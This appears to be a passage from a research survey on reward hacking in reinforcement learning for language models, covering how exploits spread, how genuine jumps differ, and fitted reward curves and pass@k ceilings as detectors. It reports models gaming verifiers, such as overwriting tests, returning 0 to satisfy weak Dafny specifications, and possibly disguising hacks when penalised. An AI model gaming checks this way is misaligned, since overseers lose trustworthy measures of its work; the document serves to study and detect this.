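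*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for inheritance under persistent errors. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems with two sets of tests, using five seeds for each. The original set had about three tests per problem, and the replacement had about a hundred. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance. On held-out problems, the models trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead after 400 steps.

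The weak tests did reward wrong programs, which raised the reward by 8.37 points, but the rate of accepted wrong programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and didn't grow, even in a run twice as long. The rate was flat in one of two further model families and declined in the other. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted wrong programs from the main experiment, judged about 48% to be truly wrong and did not verify the rest as bugs. A constant excess like this would not look odd in a reward curve, because it only shifts the curve upwards.

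The remaining disagreement is between Zhang's results and those of Egashira and colleagues, who studied very different exploits. Zhang's were separate mistakes on separate problems, such as a program that mishandles one edge case, while the triggers that Egashira and colleagues planted worked on every prompt.

### How training on one prompt changes the others

Li and colleagues isolate that difference using a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, that multiplies two digits between 2 and 9. There are only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they can compute the probability of every answer at every step instead of estimating it from samples. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong answer. They vary how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's error rate the same.

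All prompts share one set of weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Let u be the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and V the policy's average pass rate. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is −V. If the policy gives the answer equally often on every prompt and each update carries over equally to all the others, the average push is

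u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Under these assumptions, a wrong answer spreads when the verifier accepts it on a larger share of prompts than the policy's pass rate, V. At the start of Li and colleagues' main experiment, V was 0.475, so the push toward the wrong answer is −0.225 if it is accepted on a quarter of prompts and +0.525 if it is accepted on all of them. V rises as the policy improves, so an exploit that works on 60% of prompts could spread early and decline later. Li and colleagues stress that this gives only a direction, since other effects in their model are about as large.

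The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 for the base model. After training it was 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on one prompt, and 0.160 when a single wrong answer worked on all 64. The rise in the second case depends on one of the ten seeds, which ended at 0.56, while the other nine ended between 0.02 and 0.22. The median was 0.11, below the base model's level, and without the run at 0.56 the mean would also be about 0.11.

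That result comes from the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward close to its best value. Other settings give a much clearer rise:

| Training method | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer accepted on 1 of 64 prompts | Change, accepted on all 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam (a standard optimiser), smallest adequate learning rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
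| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The suppression in the middle column did not occur at the two largest learning rates under Adam, where even a wrong answer that worked on a single prompt became more common in all ten seeds. At every learning rate at which training converged, widely accepted answers still ended up more common than narrowly accepted ones. Giving each prompt its own copy of the network removed this ordering almost entirely, which is strong evidence that shared weights cause it.

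In a further experiment, the reward curve reflected little of this. Li and colleagues started from a base model that had learned both kinds of wrong answer and repaired the verifier in one of two ways. One repair stopped it accepting the single wrong answer that worked everywhere, and the other stopped it accepting the 64 wrong answers that each worked once. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, and the verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or higher after each. True accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

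Li and colleagues propose that earlier studies disagree because their exploits differ in how widely they apply. The wrong programs in Zhang's study are specific to a problem, while editing the test file, as in the Countdown-Code experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, works on any problem. In those experiments, contaminated fine-tuning data had seeded the hacking, and reinforcement learning then amplified it. The proposal is still a guess, because nobody has measured how strongly updates carry over between prompts in those settings, and Zhang found a flat rate where one would expect a decline from the toy model. Supervised training also put the wrong answers into the toy model, so it can't show how a policy finds a new exploit.

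### Qwen models that hardly hacked

EleutherAI's difficulty in producing hacking may be another case of limited reach. Its testing environment has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. The problem descriptions contain disguised hints, such as a log message from which the model could work out the exploit. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

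In one run that EleutherAI plots, the gap between the flawed and the secure verifier's rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this slow growth overstates the hacking, because many of the "hacks" were genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests, much like those in Zhang's study. The growth of the gap would be hard to distinguish from ordinary learning on a plot of the flawed verifier's reward alone.

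EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack, each finding about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%.

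Yet Qwen models hack heavily elsewhere. Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests on most held-out problems in the LeetCode study of training interventions, and Wu and Tang measured hack rates of 79% for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. In both studies, one exploit worked on every problem, so the policy hardly had to generalize between problems. With 26 exploits spread evenly over 750 problems, each would work on about 29 problems, or 4%, and Li and colleagues' analysis would predict that training on the rest suppresses it. The exploits also differ in other ways, including how hard they are to find. Training the same Qwen model twice in EleutherAI's environment, once with a single exploit open on every problem and once with all 26 spread across the problems, could test this explanation directly.

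## Can genuine learning produce an equally sudden jump?

Under the growth equation, a correct method that starts out rare but works on most training problems should take off as suddenly as an exploit. Researchers have seen this happen in runs where hacking is an unlikely explanation. A more common harmless jump happens when the model learns to put its answers in the place the verifier checks.

### Puzzles in an invented language

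*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming tasks for testing whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. Some of the tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team wrote new puzzles and invented a text language for describing the factories, so the base model is unlikely to have seen solutions. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern.

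The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. When the team rewarded only programs that passed every test, GRPO had no successes to reinforce and the model did not improve. The team then rewarded the fraction of tests passed, and this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Even so, it had moved the policy to a better starting point for the all-or-nothing reward. When the team switched back, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

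If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 768 would contain a success only about once every 13 steps, which helps explain the wait before the jump. The climb was sudden, which fits the squared growth law better than the logistic law. Under the logistic law, 450 flat steps would be followed by a climb lasting about 900 steps. The team could also make the jump happen earlier by storing successful rollouts and adding them to later batches, as expected if too few successes were causing the delay.

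Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word that normally describes small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later do well on new ones. Here the pass rate on the training problems was near zero before the jump, so the two are alike mostly in the shape of their curves. The same shape appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, and in two other sets of problems.

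One of those sets, BouncingSim, has the best evidence that the model learned a general skill. The policy must write a program that predicts where an object bouncing inside a container will be at a given time. The pass rate on the training problems stayed near zero until around step 200 and then jumped to about 0.7. The team then tested the policy on problems outside the training set:

| Test problems | Pass rate after training |
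| --- | --- |
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined, such as a container that both rotates and moves | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic motion, which needs a different approach | near 0% |

The passes alone would be weaker evidence, because the grader tolerates an error of 50 pixels by default. The way the pass rate falls makes hacking unlikely, because a trick that bypassed the grader should work about as well on hard scenes as on easy ones, and should also work on periodic motion. The results on combined scenes are also evidence against memorisation, because the policy had trained on each skill only separately.

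There was no jump on a harder Manufactoria family, where the pass rate stayed at zero even when the team rewarded partial success. Policies mastered HAS after first practising on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles, but not after practising on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory that would explain this. When a model trains on a mix of short problems and problems that need many steps, the only early rewards on the long problems come from lucky guesses, which push the policy in random directions. Meanwhile, training on the short problems keeps improving the network's internal features, even after reward on those problems has saturated. Once the features are good enough, the policy quickly goes from earning almost no reward on the long problems to mastering them. The paper proves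 a version of this as a theorem. If the theory applies to ordinary runs, a genuine jump on hard problems should follow progress on easier, related ones. An exploit needs no such preparation, so the order in which the policy masters problems is worth checking.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known sudden change in a reinforcement learning run is a change in wording. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes an "aha moment" in which the model suddenly began to use "wait" when reconsidering its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1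 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the claim in *Nature*.

At step 8,200, the engineers doubled the maximum response length, and the technical report attributes a jump in both performance and response length at that step to this change. Longer responses leave more room for reflection, so the new limit may explain part of the spike. In the same report, the combined frequency of ten reflective words, including "check", "verify" and "mistake", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level.

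The behaviour also existed before training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its more reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. Results varied in other attempts to reproduce the training. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions one group that found reflection at epoch 0, and another whose model learned to correct itself without the chatty phrasing. In *SRPO* (2025), reflection was rare early in training and then increased gradually.

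*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens in 17 of the runs. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. When a base model already used the word, reinforcement learning sometimes made it several times more frequent. In the main run of OLMo-3, an open model, it rose from 4.9 uses per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0.

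Reward can rise steeply without "wait", and "wait" can become much more frequent because the base model already used it. If both jump at once, the increase in "wait" doesn't prove that the model has learned to reason.

### Learning to write the answer where the verifier looks

In Kou and colleagues' study, the model that began at 10.8% was probably much better at mathematics than that score suggests. They note that the base model scores low under the prompt template they used. A mathematics verifier usually looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as inside a box or between two tags, and gives a reward of 0 if it isn't there, even if the answer is correct.

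Suppose a base model solves 60% of the training problems but puts its answer in the right place in only 5% of its rollouts, whether or not the answer is correct. Its pass rate is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%. If it learns to format every answer correctly, its pass rate rises to 60%, although it solves no more problems than before. By Li and colleagues' argument about shared weights, correct formatting should spread quickly because it is a single habit that helps on every prompt. The jump is not reward hacking, since the accepted answers are correct.

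Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt template affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of 500 mathematics problems when given only the question, 50.6% with the template its developers intended, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9% on five benchmarks under the same three conditions. With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% in all three cases. With DeepSeek's template, that is a gain of about 32 points, but about 25 of them only recover what the base model could already do without a template. This is true whether the template hid the answer or did other harm, such as leading the model to continue the text instead of solving the problem.

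Other studies also found that early training largely teaches the model the expected answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites Xiaomi's developers, who observed that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted their model to the function that extracts the answer. It also cites a study in which accuracy rose far more when only answers in the trained format counted than when any readable answer counted.

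In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B as it trained on grade-school mathematics. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on 13 checkpoints. Probes for mistakes planted in the reasoning scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for telling early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance on the reasoning steps. These results fit format learning, but they come from one small model, and a simple probe can miss changes.

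Engineers can estimate the effect of format by training a second copy of the model with a reward for format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used such runs as a baseline for a method that rewards the model for being confident. The method usually beat the format reward, but sometimes it did about equally well or slightly worse. If a format-only run reproduces a jump, format is enough to explain it.

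### An ambiguous case: verified programs in Dafny

A case from program verification is harder to classify. In the programming language Dafny, each program comes with a specification, a formal statement of what its output must satisfy, and an automatic checker tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input. This looks like an unusually strict verifier, because a program can't pass by getting a few test cases right.

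In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny problems and kept another 265 for validation. A program earned 1 if the checker proved it correct, 0.1 if it compiled without a proof, and 0 otherwise. The reward function also gave 0 to programs that changed the specification or switched the checker off. The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. Partial credit can't explain this rise, because the checker must have accepted at least 53% of the programs for the mean to reach 0.581.

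Tan warns that these results don't by themselves show that the model got better at verifying programs. The rise could still have been genuine, because Dafny is a rare language and a model that learned to write valid Dafny would start to earn reward on many problems at once. The policy also hadn't seen the validation problems before, although they came from the same source as the training problems and would share their flaws.

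Tan read the policy's responses to five validation problems, which the training program had logged at each checkpoint. The accepted programs were often only a line or two long, and the form of the responses hardly changed after early training. In one problem, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the policy returned 0 and passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy called it.

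Returning 0 is clearly a hack. Calling the helper is harder to judge because the program gives the right answer, so it depends on whether the aim was a working program or for the model to work out the algorithm itself. Five problems out of 265 are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from either behaviour.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the problems in a larger Dafny collection and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. In a new run on the filtered problems, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The lower reward suggests that weak specifications had helped the first run, but it doesn't show by how much, because the filter also removed easy problems and the new run drew on more sources and used a different output format. Testing the policy from the first run on filtered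 problems of the original kind would be a cleaner comparison.

The policy did learn something on the better specifications. When Tan let it read the checker's error messages and try up to four times, its pass rate on the filtered benchmark rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Checks that separate the explanations

A reward curve can't tell these explanations apart, but other evidence from the same run often can.

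| Check | New method | Answer format | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regrade rollouts from before the jump, accepting any answer format | most are still wrong | many turn out to be right | most are still wrong |
| Read accepted rollouts from before and after the jump | the solutions use the details of each problem | the work is the same, but the ending is different | the responses ignore parts of the problem or target the verifier |
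| Test on harder problems and new combinations | the pass rate falls as difficulty rises | the pass rate is close to what the base model could already do | the pass rate stays high wherever the loophole exists |

Each check can mislead. Similar puzzles have similar solutions, so responses that look alike may be genuine solutions. The transfer test works best on exploits that work on every problem, because an exploit that depends on one problem's weak specification can fail on new problems, just as a narrow skill can.

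Engineers can also check whether the intermediate steps support the answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sampled rollouts that ended in the correct answer and judged their reasoning. The reasoning was worse on problems that the base model had rarely solved, and some correct answers followed flawed steps. Early in training, the reasoning improved on problems the policy could learn, but it stayed poor on many of the others, so a correct final answer to one of those is weak evidence of skill.

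However, unused reasoning is also weak evidence of hacking. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the written reasoning affects the answer and whether it is enough to verify the answer. On tasks where both scores were low after training, separate models trained to answer without reasoning reached nearly the same accuracy. The average difference was about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 points on tasks where either score was high. A model can therefore learn to give correct answers while writing reasoning that it hardly uses.

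## Can a fitted growth curve tell normal progress from abnormal progress?

To call a jump in reward abnormal, an engineer needs an estimate of what reward would have been without it. The engineer can get one by fitting a curve to the earlier part of the run, or to other runs of the same recipe. If reward then climbs well above the curve, something happened that the curve doesn't account for.

The best-tested curve comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted

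R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far and R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems. The other symbols are:

- R₀, the pass rate before training.
- A, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B, the steepness. Each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 2^B.

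Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped.

Every 100 steps, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. With 16,000 answers on a fixed set of problems, chance typically moves the average by at most 0.4 percentage points. The team then fitted the curve by trying 71 ceilings with 100 midpoints each, finding the best B for each pair, and keeping the combination with the smallest squared error.

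The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which for most runs is about one pass through the training problems. Reward rises almost in a straight line during this phase, and with less stable recipes it often levels off early or wanders.

### How well the forecasts held

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and extrapolated from there, and the later measurements stayed close to the curve. The paper plots the match but doesn't report the average error. The clearest numerical comparison is between the fitted ceilings, which were 0.645 from the first half of the run and 0.655 from the whole run.

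This forecast was easier than it sounds, because the fitted values for the run (A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70) imply that it had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a rise of at most three percentage points. In the team's shorter tests, which extended fits from 8,000 hours to 16,000, the main recipe would go from 90% of its gain to 97%. These tests show that a run that has begun to level off keeps levelling off. They are weaker evidence about forecasts made from the steep middle of a curve.

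The flat part of the curve is the useful part for spotting a late exploit. If a run should gain under three points in its last 50,000 hours, a new exploit that adds much more than that is unlikely to look like ordinary progress.

The forecast also depends on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 for the same run when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 for both ranges.

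The fitted ceiling also varied between repeated runs, by at most 0.015 in either direction across three runs of one recipe. The team used 0.02 as its margin of error, though three runs is a small sample for estimating one. Some recipes also deviated from their fitted curves for reasons unrelated to hacking. The one modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more responses reached the length limit.

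### A worked example

Suppose a fit gives R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.5. At 8,000 hours, (C_mid/C)^B is 0.5^1.5 = 0.354, so the run should have made 74% of its total gain (1/1.354). The predicted pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.74, or about 0.50. If the observed pass rate is 0.58, the residual (observed minus predicted) is 0.08.

This residual is about twenty times the largest typical sampling error. It is also much larger than the difference between runs, since raising the ceiling by 0.02 raises the forecast at 8,000 hours by only 0.015. The ceiling would have to be about 0.71 for the curve to pass through 0.58 with the other values unchanged.

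However, the comparison is fair only if the fit used enough of the run. A fit that stopped at 4,000 hours, before the curve began to flatten, would barely constrain the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes more generally that the ceiling can't be identified reliably from a run that never gets near it. Most of its runs were short, and it replaced the sigmoid with a simpler approximation.

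If an exploit caused the whole residual, it would appear in about one rollout in six, because it adds reward only on the half of attempts that would otherwise fail. An exploit in 4% of rollouts would add 0.02 to the mean reward, which is within the margin of error. Hacking therefore has to be fairly common to produce a convincing residual, and hacks that replace correct solutions leave no residual.

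The sign of the residual depends on how the held-out problems are graded. If the grader has the same loophole as the training verifier, hacking pushes the pass rate above the curve. If the grader is stricter, hacking can push the pass rate below the curve, because hacks that replace legitimate solutions fail.

### Two laws that fit equally well

The choice of curve matters most when forecasting beyond the fitted data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice with GRPO, once on mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus some coding. They fitted both curves to scores on five benchmarks up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

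Up to step 200, the log-linear and sigmoid laws were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely. The run with extra coding problems levelled off, so the sigmoid did better and the log-linear law overestimated scores by a growing margin. The runs were planned to differ only in the coding problems, so an engineer couldn't have chosen the right law in advance from the training recipe. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

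The worked example could also use a log-linear law that touches the sigmoid at its midpoint. At 8,000 hours both curves give 0.50, so the residual is 0.08 either way. At 16,000 hours the log-linear law gives 0.61 and the sigmoid gives 0.56, so an observed 0.61 would be exactly on the log-linear curve but 0.05 above the sigmoid.

A curve can also fit well and have meaningless parameters. For the mathematics run on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid had an R² of 0.895 (1 would be a perfect fit), but its midpoint was at about step 20,000, while the fit covered only 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that the fitted midpoint is not a measured onset of saturation and that the fitted ceilings don't establish long-run limits.

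Their theory helps explain why several formulas fit. They model training as a shift of probability towards valid strategies, and prove that both the sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate the resulting curve over a limited range. The guarantee is loose for wide ranges. In one of their examples, where the probability of a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, it allows errors of up to 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear law. An exploit that the verifier accepts would also count as valid in this model, so its growth would fit the same laws over a limited range.

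### What the curve leaves out

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to held-out problems, but most dashboards show training reward, which behaves differently. Each of their training steps samples 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. At an average pass rate of 0.5, chance typically moves the step's mean by 0.018 to 0.072, depending on how much pass rates differ between prompts, so a residual of 0.08 on a single step could be noise. Their recipe also permanently drops any prompt once its pass rate reaches 0.9, so the training average can fall while the policy improves.

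Other teams have fitted curves to training scores, though not to the plain average reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same sigmoid to the cumulative solve rate on training problems, and the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when the team dropped data. A cumulative rate can't go down, so it is smoother than the reward of the current policy. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers game-playing agents, found the mean reward per game too irregular and instead fitted an Elo rating, a measure of relative skill.

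The excluded early phase is a bigger problem, because many exploits take off then. The cutoff of 1,500 GPU-hours falls at about step 1,000 in most of Khatri and colleagues' runs. The exploits in the LeetCode environment, in Wu and Tang's runs and in Su's run had all taken off by about step 400. Steps differ in size between these experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the fit would probably exclude all three takeoffs.

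In the largest run, adding the first 1,500 hours back into the fit hardly changed the fitted values. This is weak evidence that the sigmoid describes the early phase, because the run took 7,400 steps over 100,000 hours. Its first 1,500 hours therefore cover about 110 steps and contain only one or two of some 75 measurements.

Hacking is even harder to detect when it begins at the start of a run, because the curve is then fitted to the inflated rewards. With weak tests like those in Zhang's study, which inflated the reward from the first few steps, the fitted sigmoid would just have a higher ceiling, and there is no agreed value to compare that ceiling with. The ceiling ranged from 0.585 to 0.710 across the large runs that Khatri and colleagues tabulate, and in an earlier experiment higher numerical precision alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

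Refitting causes the same trouble later in a run. If the engineer updates the fit after every evaluation, the curve bends towards the jump and the residual shrinks. The fit has to use only evaluations from before the suspicious period.

### Why averages are smooth

These curves are smooth partly because they average over many problems that the policy learns at different times. The clearest evidence comes from outside training. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave five AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as software projects and scientific analyses. The agents improved by acting on feedback within each task, while their weights stayed fixed.

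Each agent's best score so far, averaged over all 134 tasks, followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of time, with an R² of at least 0.997. Like a cumulative solve rate, this score can't fall, which helps to smooth it. A sigmoid fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point on a 100-point scale. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points against the sigmoid's 0.390. A log-linear law had an error of 0.717.

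Some single-task scores rose smoothly, while others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. The fit became steadily more precise as the team averaged over more tasks. When the agent had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave analysis, only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after feedback showed that one component of the score was lagging and the agent spent an hour recalibrating it.

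If the same holds for training, a jump on one problem or a narrow benchmark is ordinary, but a jump in an average over a thousand problems needs a cause that acts on many of them at once. That cause could be an exploit that works everywhere, but it could also be a new answer format, a skill that many problems share, or a change to the training procedure.

### How steep an exploit would look

An exploit that spreads according to the growth equation also follows an S-curve, but when plotted against training steps rather than the logarithm of compute. Against log compute, the curve looks unusually steep, and its steepness can be calculated.

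If compute is proportional to steps, an exploit's apparent exponent at its midpoint depends only on how common the exploit was at the start (p₀). In the compute curve, the exponent B is the rate at which the log of the ratio of gain made to gain remaining rises with ln C. An exploit's log-odds rise by k per step, which at step t is a rate of k × t per unit of ln t, so its apparent exponent at the midpoint is k × t_mid. The growth equation gives t_mid = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/k, so k cancels and the apparent exponent is ln((1 − p₀)/p₀). Under the squared growth law, k also cancels, but the exponents are larger.

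| Share of rollouts with the exploit at the start | Apparent exponent, logistic law | Apparent exponent, squared law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 253 |

The exponents of the fitted progress curves are mostly lower. For the large runs of Khatri and colleagues, B ranges from 1.09 to 2.44 when training is measured in GPU-hours. Exponents based on steps tend to be higher, because responses usually lengthen during training and later steps therefore take more GPU time. Cheng and colleagues report both kinds, and their step-based exponents range from 0.53 to 3.05. Under the logistic law, an exploit would have an exponent as low as 3.05 only if it started in at least 4.5% of rollouts.

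With B = 2.44, a run's total compute grows sixfold as it goes from 10% to 90% of its final gain. For an exploit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts, compute only doubles over the same range. Prime Intellect's runs with the word "silver" were steeper still, with apparent exponents between 9 and 18 if the fast ramp began at a share of about 1%.

An exponent this high is good evidence that something rare has spread across many problems at once, but it need not be an exploit. The jump on the invented factory puzzles was just as steep. On a sigmoid with B = 3.05, compute would have had to grow about twentyfold to climb from 1% to 99% of the gain. So a genuine skill produced a curve at least as abnormal as many exploits would.

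A low exponent doesn't rule out reward hacking either. An exploit that the base model already uses often will grow gradually, and one that works on a few problems at a time will be smoothed out in the average, as legitimate learning is.

### Has anyone tested it?

No published study appears to have tested a fitted reward curve as a detector of hacking, though a paper on another subject may include such a test. *SimHack* comes closest, but it forecasts onset from runs in which someone has already labelled the hacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes several ways of monitoring a run, including one that perturbs the policy's outputs and checks how the evaluator responds, and one that looks for extreme outliers in the model's internal representations. Neither of these two methods examines the growth of reward.

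*SimHack* warns that interventions during training can teach models to disguise their hacking. Penalising suspected hacks carries this risk, but a fitted curve that engineers only look at would avoid it, because the curve isn't part of the reward.

The LeetCode environment with the overwritable tests would suit a first test, because its creators trained the same model with and without the loophole. The curve and its normal spread could be estimated from several clean runs, and the hacked runs would show how far reward must depart from the curve to trigger an alarm. Fresh clean runs would give the rate of false alarms. But those runs lasted only 200 steps, so the test would need a curve that describes the early phase, which the published sigmoid fits mostly leave out. The test should also include a run with a sudden but genuine gain, such as one on the factory puzzles, since clean runs that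 all improve gradually would make the detector look better than it is.

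## Does the base model's success over many attempts limit how high reward should go?

A fitted curve needs a stretch of normal training, so it can't reveal hacking that begins at the start of a run. Before training, an engineer can instead sample the base model many times on each training prompt and measure the share of prompts it solves at least once. If reinforcement learning only makes the model do reliably what it already does occasionally, mean training reward should not rise above that share. Researchers disagree about whether that condition holds.

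### Pass@k and the check

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a prompt passes. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one prompt

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of prompts, pass@k is the average of this quantity, and pass@1 is the mean reward. A prompt with p = 0.02 has a pass@64 of 73% and a pass@256 of 99%.

Engineers don't know p and have to estimate it from n attempts, of which c passed. Putting c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the formula flattens as p grows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use an unbiased estimator from earlier work on code generation:

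1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 2 passes in 16 attempts and k = 8, the estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.77, while the simple formula gives 0.66. The difference matters here because a ceiling that is too low causes false alarms. The estimator works only for k up to n.

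In a hypothetical set of 100 training prompts, the base model passes half the time on 40, 2% of the time on another 30, and never on the last 30. The table gives the number of prompts it would solve, on average, within k attempts.

| Prompts | p | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 256 | No limit on k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 29.8 | 30 |
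| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass@k over all 100 | | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Suppose training reward on these prompts reaches 0.85. A policy that passed every time on the first 70 prompts would earn only 0.70, so at least 0.15 comes from the other 30, which the base model never solved. The policy must therefore pass on those 30 at least half the time. The engineer should read the rollouts on those prompts first.

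A reward of 0.65 would also exceed pass@64, but the model could reach it without any new ability by becoming more reliable on the 2% prompts. The ceiling should therefore use a large k. Even then, a prompt with no passes in 256 attempts may have a pass rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the pass rate is 0.1%, the base model fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

Comparing rewards prompt by prompt is more sensitive than comparing averages. A policy with a mean reward of 0.60 is below the ceiling even if 0.10 of that reward comes from the 30 prompts that the base model never solved. The extra work is modest, since 256 attempts at 100 prompts make 25,600 rollouts, the same number as 50 training steps with batches of 512.

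Both measurements should use the same prompts, template, length limit and sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness). If the base model rarely puts its answer where the verifier checks for it, the measured ceiling will be too low, so the engineer should count correct answers in any format.

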